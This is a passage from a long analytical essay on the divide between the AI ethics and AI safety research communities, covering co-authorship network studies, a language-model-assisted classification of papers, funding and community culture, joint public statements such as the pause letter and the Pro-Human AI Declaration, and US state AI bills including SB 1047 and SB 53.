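Some links will fall within a group by chance. Roytburg and Miller therefore kept every link in place, shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, and recalculated homophily, repeating the process 1,000 times. If the groups are about the same size, roughly half the links in a shuffled network stay within a group. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the observed 83.1%.

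The labels are less reliable. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% used keywords from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller call them "mixed". They don't explain how they counted links to mixed authors. The three percentages fit together exactly if there are no such links, as in the ten-link example, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each to one side. Either way, the 83.1% doesn't count mixed authors as a separate category, though they make up about half of this group.

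Keywords can also misclassify a paper. "Explainability" is on the list of safety keywords, so a paper on how to explain a hiring decision to a rejected applicant would count at least partly as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simpler definition that counts any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Audits of hiring software would then qualify, and most of the distinction between the two fields would disappear. But they argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their own work.

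### How fragile are the bridges?

*Mind the Gap!* also reports in its abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Its results table gives this figure for authors instead of papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, where each step links two people who wrote a paper together.

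Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, but this concentration has little to do with the divide between ethics and safety. When they shuffled the ethics and safety labels, the best-connected 5% of researchers still lay on 86.4% of the routes between the groups. A few people write many papers with many different co-authors, so most routes between any two groups will pass through them.

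Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks, so the fields are further apart than expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could reach each other in five steps, compared with 23.6% within safety. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a short route to someone in safety than to a colleague in ethics. On this evidence, AI ethics is a collection of loosely connected groups rather than a single camp.

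### Preference and opportunity

People choose their co-authors from those they meet, but a shuffled network treats everyone as equally free to work with everyone else. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018) distinguishes choice homophily, which comes from people's preferences, from induced homophily, which comes from limited opportunities.

Suppose a safety researcher works in a laboratory with nine safety colleagues and one ethics colleague. If she picks her co-authors at random, about 90% of her links will stay within safety, although she has no preference. Writing a paper with one safety researcher will also probably introduce her to that person's other co-authors, who mostly work on safety too. The 2018 study found that, under the right circumstances, such introductions can greatly amplify a slight initial preference. *Unveiling homophily beyond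 the pool of opportunities* (2024) adds that homophily also depends on how large and how active each group is. An 83.1% share could therefore result from strong dislike, a mild preference or a lack of nearby colleagues working on the other subject.

The two fields have had few places to meet. AI ethics has had two conferences since 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES). *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) observed that AI safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger events. Many safety researchers published on forums or their laboratories' websites instead. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes them as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

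### Four ways to treat the other field

Researchers who never write papers together may still read each other's work closely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of this in the text of 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. They included all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES to represent AI ethics. The other 1,780 papers, on AI safety, came from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from preprints by 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

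They gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns, concepts or methods of both. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | What it means | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Not dealing with the substance of the other field's views | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
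| Compartmentalised coexistence | Pursuing separate agendas side by side, with only rhetorical acknowledgement of the other field | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | Mapping disagreements while looking for common ground and joint work | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

(They could not obtain the full text of 19 papers, which the table leaves out.)

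Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. It classifies any paper with little or no discussion of the other field as disengaged, yet facial recognition, for example, is irrelevant to a paper on how a robot can explore a room without breaking things.

Among the rarer modes, the two fields differ mainly in confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (26 papers against six), for instance by arguing that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they do. Safety papers were more likely to bridge (38 papers against 21), but this is mainly because more of them mention the other field. About 40% of safety papers refer to AI ethics at least once, while 25% of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Among the papers that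 refer to the other field, about 5% in each field bridge, but 5.5% of ethics papers confront, compared with 0.9% of safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging but see a use for every mode. Confrontation can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative and why. Disengagement lets people finish technical work without first settling a moral dispute, and coexistence can keep a broad coalition together when dealing with a regulator. Bridging also has a drawback, since two fields that pursue separate lines of inquiry may find things that a merged one would miss.

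### How far to trust the scores

The language model GPT-6 Luna scored the papers. The two researchers then scored 272 themselves: the 172 that the model had initially placed in one of the rarer modes, and 100 picked at random from the rest.

The researchers measured how well their scores agreed with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two scorers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. If chance alone would produce agreement on 50 papers in 100, a kappa of 0.48 would mean agreement on 74, because (74 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.48. Where the researchers disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own score if they found the reasons justified. This raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement.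 But the later figures are not an independent check, because the researchers had read the model's reasons before revising their scores.

They also checked only 100 of the roughly 3,360 papers that the model considered disengaged. Even if the model was right about all 100, it could have been wrong about as many as 3% of the others, or around 100 papers. More than nine in ten papers would still be disengaged, but the counts of 72, 59 and 32 could be well below the true figures, as could the differences between the fields, which are calculated from those counts.

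### Problems the fields already share

A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers in the three rarer modes and noted each risk or remedy they discussed. It also noted whether the paper endorsed the point, accepted it with conditions, contested it or only described it. The notes fell into 15 themes, and no theme was significantly more common in one field than in the other. Papers endorsed the point in 71% of the 1,254 notes, accepted it with conditions in 26% and contested it in only 1.4%. In both fields, papers most often attached conditions or objections to the theme that technical safeguards are never sufficient by themselves.

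With 71 ethics papers and 92 safety papers, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. Nobody compared these notes with an independent human reading. People who discuss another field have probably chosen a subject both fields care about, so these papers can't represent the thousands that stay within one field.

The most common theme, found in about three-quarters of the papers from each field, was whether evaluations measure what they are supposed to. On the ethics side, one team complained that many benchmarks never clearly define what they claim to measure. On the safety side, another tested "probes", tools that read a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a sentence as true, and found that they might be picking up something else, such as whether the sentence contains a "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for bridging the two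 fields is a joint account of what evaluations can establish. Both of the legislator's bills would need such an account, since an audit of hiring software proves little if the test résumés are unlike real ones, as does a frontier test if a model's score has no clear connection to what it could do outside the laboratory.

Both communities also face the problem of safeguards that interfere with each other. Methods for making a language model less toxic have also biased it against marginalised groups, so one team's fix can fail by another team's measure. Researchers need to study the two effects together, but hardly any do. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, a subject that appears in 20% of disengaged papers. Researchers who work across the two fields tend to focus instead on moral questions, such as whose values a system should learn.

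Bridging papers in safety discuss auditing more often than those in ethics. Of the 38 safety papers, 13 discuss what public overseers need to know and what powers they should have, compared with one of the 21 ethics papers, although ethics researchers developed many of the auditing methods now in use. Only one theme, how openly developers should share research and models, differed significantly in frequency between the modes.

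### Recruits and money

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately limited their study to research problems. They left out worldviews, funding and community life, which they thought sociologists and anthropologists should study, and they accept that funding and community life may be the main causes of confrontation.

Some of that fieldwork exists for AI safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This community grew out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They studied four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

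They sketch a typical path into the field. A computer science student who worries about the consequences of her work joins a student group, where she reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She finds forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. She has encountered no hostility to AI ethics along the way, but quite possibly she hasn't come across any work on AI ethics either.

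Career advice can steer people in the same direction. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, puts power-seeking AI systems first in its menu of the world's most pressing problems and offers guides to careers in AI safety research and AI governance. The menu's 13 problems include climate change, factory farming and space governance, but not algorithmic discrimination or surveillance.

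Funding followed similar routes. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through his Future Fund. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the grants strengthened the community and widened its influence, and the community outlived the fund, which dissolved after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular field with overlapping funding networks. It also accuses AI safety of deep ties to eugenics, so the paper would probably count as radical confrontation itself.

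Funding can separate people who want the same things. Bo and colleagues point out that applicants can infer which methods a funder values from programme names like "Superalignment Fast Grants" before they write a proposal. Costs also influence which methods researchers choose. One of their interviewees lost a grant and had to abandon an experiment with human participants, budgeted at $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A young researcher could choose the computational paper because it is cheaper, without having any view on whether extinction matters more than discrimination.

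*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns, drawing on fieldwork by Ahmed and colleagues, that members of the AI safety community risk all thinking alike because they know one another well, share a jargon and rely heavily on trust and reputation. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of an online community that discusses AI risk, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Discussion there shifted towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT appeared, and most posters wrote about the full range of risks instead of splitting into factions.

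AI ethics has had much less scrutiny of this kind. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore it in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe comparable work on it as "largely lacking". Because fieldworkers have mostly studied the safety side, readers could easily be misled into thinking that only that side is insular. Jargon, reputation and favourite funders are common in academic life, and the co-authorship figures for the two fields, 73.5% and 68.2%, are fairly close.

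### Training, venues or values?

In these records, the two communities are largely separate, with very little open conflict. Conference papers probably understate the conflict, because reviewers discourage personal attacks and the angriest exchanges take place in magazines and on social media. For example, Gebru's 2022 attack on effective altruism and Häggström's essay would not appear in either set of papers.

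The fields may be separate because their values are incompatible, or because their members learned different methods, attended different conferences and applied to different funders. Some evidence favours the second explanation. In their survey, Bo and colleagues also asked respondents to rate four scenarios, including human extinction and biased decisions about people, by likelihood and severity combined. The ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines, although views on methods did. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) also uses theories of knowledge to explain what people in responsible AI are "really arguing about". It contrasts functionalist approaches, which tend to test a model in isolation, with constructivist ones.

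But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a joint conference, so their survey probably missed people who can't stand the other field. Training is also hard to separate from values. A student angry about injustice may choose sociology for that reason, and five years in a sociology department may then strengthen those values. Comparing only people with the same training would therefore remove part of the influence of values along with that of training.

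Better evidence would account for which co-authors were available to each researcher. *Opportunity and choice in social networks* (2008) proposes a way to distinguish preference from opportunity where several sets of data are available. Suppose some safety researchers work in departments where half the researchers work on ethics. If about half of their local co-authors work on ethics, opportunity explains the national pattern, but if 83% of those co-authors still work on safety, the researchers prefer to work with other safety researchers.

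Researchers might be choosing co-authors with familiar methods or co-authors with familiar values. A survey of moral views in both fields could help show which, if it also recorded who writes with whom. If an engineer who puts discrimination first works with engineers who put extinction first, but never with sociologists who share her priorities, method is the barrier. If she works with the sociologists but never with those engineers, that would suggest the barrier is values.

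An experiment would be more convincing still. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a joint conference, but nobody assigned people to it at random, and early reports are mixed. Roytburg and Miller noticed that its call for papers still put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks, and an interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". A funder could award 100 joint fellowships by lottery among 200 qualified applicants, pairing each winner with a supervisor from the other field. If after three years the winners had many more co-authors in the other field than the losers did, that would show that lack of opportunity had been keeping people apart. If the winners had gone back to their old circles, the funder could ask them why, and they could answer from experience of working with the other field.

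## Joint public statements: who signed and who refused

People in AI ethics rarely write papers with people in AI safety, but signing a public statement takes only a few minutes. Since 2023, campaigners have published four prominent statements about the dangers of advanced AI, three organised by the Future of Life Institute and one by the Center for AI Safety.

### The pause letter and the reply

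In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

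In the letter, the institute called for more than the title suggests, including new regulators, independent audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, and institutions to cope with disruption to the economy and democracy.

By early May 2023, 27,565 people had signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Olle Häggström and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as "notably absent".

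The institute cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI posed profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. Three days after the letter appeared, they set out where they agreed and disagreed in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (2023).

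They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions and that it was time to act. Their demand that companies answer for what their products do resembles the letter's demand for liability.

But they rejected the letter's account of the danger. They said the "powerful digital minds" it warned of were imaginary, and that such language leads people to trust systems like ChatGPT uncritically and to blame the software for harm instead of the people who built it. They attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, and described the institute as broadly aligned with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans". They also objected to the idea that society needed time to adapt to AI, arguing that companies choose what to build and governments can regulate those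 choices.

Another dispute was over who should decide. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for the people most affected, such as immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, and artists whose work companies had used without permission. They did not want academics enjoying an "AI summer" to replace executives as decision-makers, because many of those academics depend on Silicon Valley's money.

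Gebru also objected to the citation on other grounds. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quotes her as saying that one of the paper's main points was the harm done by *claiming* that language models have "human-competitive intelligence", which is how the letter described them. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

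In their reply, Gebru and colleagues overstated one point when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, among which they included the spread of synthetic media. The letter raised the question of whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and it proposed watermarking, which they supported, to help with this problem. They were right that the letter did not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

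Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the letter was dividing AI's critics from one another as well as from AI's boosters. Yet within the same week, both groups asked for watermarks and for companies to be held responsible. Their dispute over "digital minds" was largely factual by the stipulation test. But even if they had agreed about the technology, they would still have had to settle who should have a say.

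### One sentence on extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. They did not ask anyone to stop training models or pass a particular law.

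*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the one-sentence statement by the day of publication. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer. Two months earlier, the leading companies had kept away from a letter that would have interrupted their work. The new statement did not call for any interruption, which probably explains why their senior people signed it better than a change of mind does.

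People who sign a demanding statement don't always act in line with it. Musk signed the pause letter and then founded his own AI laboratory (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026).

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement compared extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but not with discrimination or labour abuse, so people could sign it without ranking AI's harms against one another. Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed, although she thinks that many smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the head of Google's centre for responsible AI also signed. Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and other "immediate AI risks" in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, but signing the statement did not mean endorsing the press release.

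Seth Lazar, Arvind Narayanan and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard published a dissent at the time. They argued that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to accumulate power and wealth, rather than from the technology itself.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, along with five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

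The pause would have ended after six months unless renewed, whereas this ban would have no end date. But the ban was milder in that a company could keep releasing more powerful models as long as none of them counted as superintelligence. The institute did not say how much agreement makes a consensus or who would measure it, so a company and its critics could both support the wording and later disagree about whether the conditions had been met.

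Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible might refuse to sign a call for a ban, even though she would lose nothing under one, because asking for a ban suggests that companies are able to build it. Gebru and colleagues had made a similar objection to the pause letter. The demand also did not mention present harms, so it gave people who put those harms first no other reason to sign.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

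In January 2026 about 90 people gathered at a hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, Nguyen (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside trade unionists, and progressive organisers beside Trump supporters. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen.

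The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had noticed that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. The institute had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference at Asilomar, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles that came out of it.

The new document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), appeared on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings:

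- Keeping Humans in Charge. Governments should prohibit superintelligence on the same two conditions as in October. Powerful systems need an off-switch, and developers must not design AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown.
- Avoiding Concentration of Power. There should be no AI monopolies and no bailouts for AI companies. People should share the economic benefits broadly, and major changes to work and society need democratic support.
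- Protecting the Human Experience. Companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment to AI. They must test chatbots before release, as drug companies test medicines, to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts.
- Human Agency and Liberty. The law must not treat AI systems as persons, and people should have power over their personal data.
- Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies. Developers should be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, under independent safety standards.

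About 300 organisations (a few listed twice) and some 900 individuals have signed. The labour groups among them include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The AFL-CIO, the American union federation, is separate from the institute and did not sign. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also signed. The signers most concerned with catastrophe include the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt frontier development.

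The most surprising individual signer is Meredith Whittaker, who has complained that talk of a machine takeover diverts attention from the power of a few firms. The declaration devotes a heading to that power, so her signature does not mean she has changed her mind. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide, had a different reason to sign.

Signatories endorsed protections for children, a ban on superintelligence and limits on monopolies together, whichever of these had led them to sign. Some individual principles also combine concerns about present harms and catastrophe. One calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for either prohibited products aimed at children or catastrophic harm. Another requires companies to describe their systems' abilities honestly. People who think companies exaggerate what AI can do would support it, as would people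 who think they conceal dangerous abilities. This is what Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement.

The principles offer workers less than the list of unions suggests. The preamble, which the Future of Life Institute wrote alone, warns of companies replacing people in most jobs, but the principles contain only general promises of shared prosperity and a democratic say over changes to work. They don't cover wages, software that dismisses employees, or employers monitoring their staff. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added its own supplement.

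The declaration also never uses the words "discrimination" and "surveillance". The rejected applicant could appeal to the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. The declaration would support the legislator's testing bill much more directly, because it calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems before developers build them.

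### How much did the signers agree to?

Signatories agree to less than the text suggests, since they agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's PDF version. Project Liberty Institute, a technology non-profit, signed with a comment that some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration". Those are the provisions that would cost companies money, so disagreement is likely to appear once somebody has to draft them.

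Nguyen reports that 94% of those at the meeting approved even the least popular principle. About 90 people attended, so at most five objected to any one principle. But five objections to each of 33 principles would make 165, so every participant could have objected to at least one. The figure is also weak evidence of what people who weren't there thought, because the organisers chose the guests.

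Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, noticed that political tension remained at the meeting, but was surprised by how quickly people agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons. Nguyen also quotes Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who missed the meeting but helped with the draft. She said her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". Weingarten thought legislators could ignore a teachers' union asking for child safety, but would be nervous if churches, other unions and some political opponents joined in.

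The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. They preferred human control to speed by eight to one, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until scientists agreed it could be developed safely, while 9% disagreed. The pollsters asked them to choose between a description of AI policy that stressed control and accountability and one that stressed speed and minimal regulation. They did not ask voters to choose between protecting children and preventing a catastrophe, so the poll measures the popularity of regulation but not which harms people would put first.

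Spending money is better evidence of commitment than signing a statement. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, announced that the institute would spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five American states, which shows how much the campaign matters to the organiser. Judging how much the rest of the declaration matters to the teachers' union would require knowing whether the union lobbies for the superintelligence ban when the same bill doesn't also cover children's safety.

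### Who stayed out

In July 2025 more than 90 organisations, most of them concerned with present harms, launched a People's AI Action Plan to oppose the Trump administration's AI policy. The AI Now Institute lists the members. Ten of them later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, including the teachers' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and TechEquity. Five of the best-known organisations in AI ethics and digital rights did not sign: AI Now itself, Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, Data & Society, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

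It is unclear why they stayed out, or whether they had the chance to help write the text, because the guest list for New Orleans is private. The two documents suggest possible reasons. The members of the People's AI Action Plan complained about AI in immigration and policing, where they said authorities routinely violate people's rights. They wanted affected communities to be able to decide that some AI technologies "are never used at all", and they worried about clean air and water. None of these subjects has its own principle in the declaration. Gebru had also called the organiser's ideology dangerous in 2023, and some groups may have been unwilling to appear next to Bannon, but these are guesses about motive.

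Other critics, a group of students and academics, complain in Critical AI's 2026 manifesto *Stanford, are you awake?* that superintelligence and other "speculative risks" get disproportionate attention. They blame funding from AI companies and effective altruists, and say it draws attention away from harms such as mass surveillance, pollution from data centres and hidden labour. They want governments to regulate AI sector by sector, as they regulate aviation, and are "not calling for a ban, a moratorium, or a return to analog".

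Yet David Evan Harris, a scholar at Berkeley, signed both this manifesto and the declaration calling for a ban on superintelligence. These positions are compatible, since a person may think a danger is discussed too much and still want governments to prohibit it, particularly if signing commits him only to the spirit of the prohibition. Signatures can therefore be a misleading way to sort people into camps.

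### The coalition afterwards

Such an alliance can narrow quickly. Humans First, one of the groups that signed, held a public meeting in New York in March 2026 with organisers from both left and right. Exactly a month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, it announced that it would become an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for an "America First AI policy". Its members may still want the same rules for AI companies, but a progressive who wanted to work with them would now have to join a conservative organisation or stay outside it.

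The Future of Life Institute and its allies also set up a more permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which says it has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. It plans to coordinate policy, design safe and open AI systems, work with countries other than the United States and China, develop campaign messages, and encourage demand for better products. Its website reports no laws passed or products built as a result.

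The coalition's leadership is narrower than the declaration's list of signers. Its steering committee consists of Mila (Bengio's research institute in Montreal), the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact, Project Liberty and the Future of Life Institute. No union, church or parents' group has a seat. That may be convenient for an organisation that has to raise money and write policy, but these groups supplied much of the declaration's breadth and have little control over which of its 33 principles come first.

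### The calls for a slowdown

The 2026 calls to slow AI development came from inside the industry, which the New Orleans organisers had kept out. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted tools for a slowdown, and in September the heads of several developers called for an actual slowdown.

Signing was probably riskier for the employees than for most signers of open letters, because they were asking a government to prepare limits on their own employers' work. A chief executive risks less by calling for a slowdown that would apply to every company. Until a law or agreement binds his rivals too, he can keep building at full speed and say he has no choice.

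Critics focused on present harms had to decide whether such calls were an opportunity or publicity. Natasha Lennard dismissed the executives' warnings as a distraction, while Evan Greer took the danger seriously. Greer's organisation, Fight for the Future, belongs to the People's AI Action Plan and did not sign the Pro-Human AI Declaration. An organisation's absence from the declaration is therefore a poor guide to whether it takes catastrophic risk seriously.

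Lennard and Greer would both benefit from asking exactly what would slow down. A limit on the total computing power that companies may use for training could reduce the need for new data centres, which would address one of Lennard's concerns. A limit only on AI systems that do AI research might not affect data centres, weapons or hiring software. Someone who puts present harms first could support that limit as a precaution but would still need a second measure for the harms she cares about most.

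### Changed minds or a wider invitation?

The table compares the concerns Gebru and colleagues raised in their 2023 reply with the pause letter and with the declaration three years later.

| Concern in the 2023 reply | Pause letter (2023) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked synthetic media | Watermarks | Clear labels |
| Companies that escape responsibility | Liability for harm | Liability, with criminal penalties for some executives |
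| Power in a few hands | One sentence on "unelected tech leaders" | A heading with six principles |
| People mistaking software for a sentient being | Speaks of "digital minds" itself | AI must identify itself as nonhuman and not claim experiences it lacks |
| Secret training data and model designs | General call for transparency | General call for transparency |
| Exploited workers | Nothing | Shared prosperity and a democratic say over changes to work |
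| Surveillance of migrants and women | Nothing | General rights over personal data |

The declaration does more for present harms in five of the seven rows, though only slightly more in the last two. But coverage did not grow steadily over the three years, because the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement came in between and neither included any demands about present harms. The breadth of each text seems to have depended on whom the organisers hoped to attract. The declaration repeated the October 2025 ban almost word for word five months later, alongside 32 other principles.

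Bengio, Russell, Acemoglu and the privacy advocate Marc Rotenberg supported both the pause in 2023 and the declaration in 2026. They may always have cared about monopolies and children, but nobody had asked them to sign for those causes in 2023. Weingarten's remark about parallel tracks also suggests that the organisers found people who already agreed with them.

Tegmark has a strategic reason for including present harms. TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* reports his argument that child safety is the most promising way to get a law requiring tests before release, which governments could later extend to other risks. He may also care about the children for their own sake. Parents might not mind what his motive is as long as chatbots are tested, but his allies have reason to ask whether he would give up those tests to get a law on testing frontier models.

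The strongest sign of a change at the institute is in its preamble. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues associated the institute with a posthuman future, but in the 2026 preamble the institute condemned an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The preamble alone can't show whether the institute's views had changed, the 2023 description was unfair, or the institute wanted religious conservatives to sign.

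There is less sign of movement from the other side. Gebru was still a sceptic in 2026, and her institute's name is not on the declaration. Arvind Narayanan has admitted that he was wrong about the distraction argument. This is better evidence of a changed mind than any of the signatures, because he said what he used to believe and that he no longer believed it.

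## Laws and bills: where the demands combine and where they conflict

A law, unlike a declaration, gives someone duties, money or power, so its supporters have to settle what its words require. American legislators have had to do this several times since 2024, mostly with bills about frontier models.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused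 harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, three of the bill's main backers, responded together to its veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The fund campaigns against catastrophic risk. Encode Justice, a youth group, began in 2020 by opposing a risk-scoring algorithm for California's courts. Economic Security California Action works on inequality and corporate power. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. All of them could want large developers to be held responsible for harm, even if they had different harms in mind.

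OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Brice describes "an intense lobbying campaign" by the industry. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would damage open-source and academic research. Legislators had already removed some of the bill's powers. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that they replaced a planned enforcement department with a board before a committee vote.

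The state's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill sorted models by size and ignored whether anyone used them for "critical decision-making" or with sensitive data. It would have covered a very large model doing something trivial but not a small program that screens job applicants.

This sounds like putting present harms first, and Newsom added that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The legislature had found time for bills on both present harms and catastrophe, so the veto did not help rejected job applicants.

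Much of his objection was factual, since he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. In November 2026, as described in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report he had commissioned recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. Two years of new evidence may have changed his mind, though the politics had also changed.

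### The transparency laws

After the veto, state legislators asked for less. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that new bills on frontier AI in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability. All three would require major developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks.

California enacted Wiener's SB 53 in 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, as they had SB 1047, and this time Anthropic endorsed the bill. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already protects whistleblowers and makes developers report serious incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will give developers with revenue above $500 million only 72 hours to do so. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind the New York law, has since signed a letter warning of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

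Illinois legislators passed SB 315 to make the largest AI models more transparent and their developers more accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

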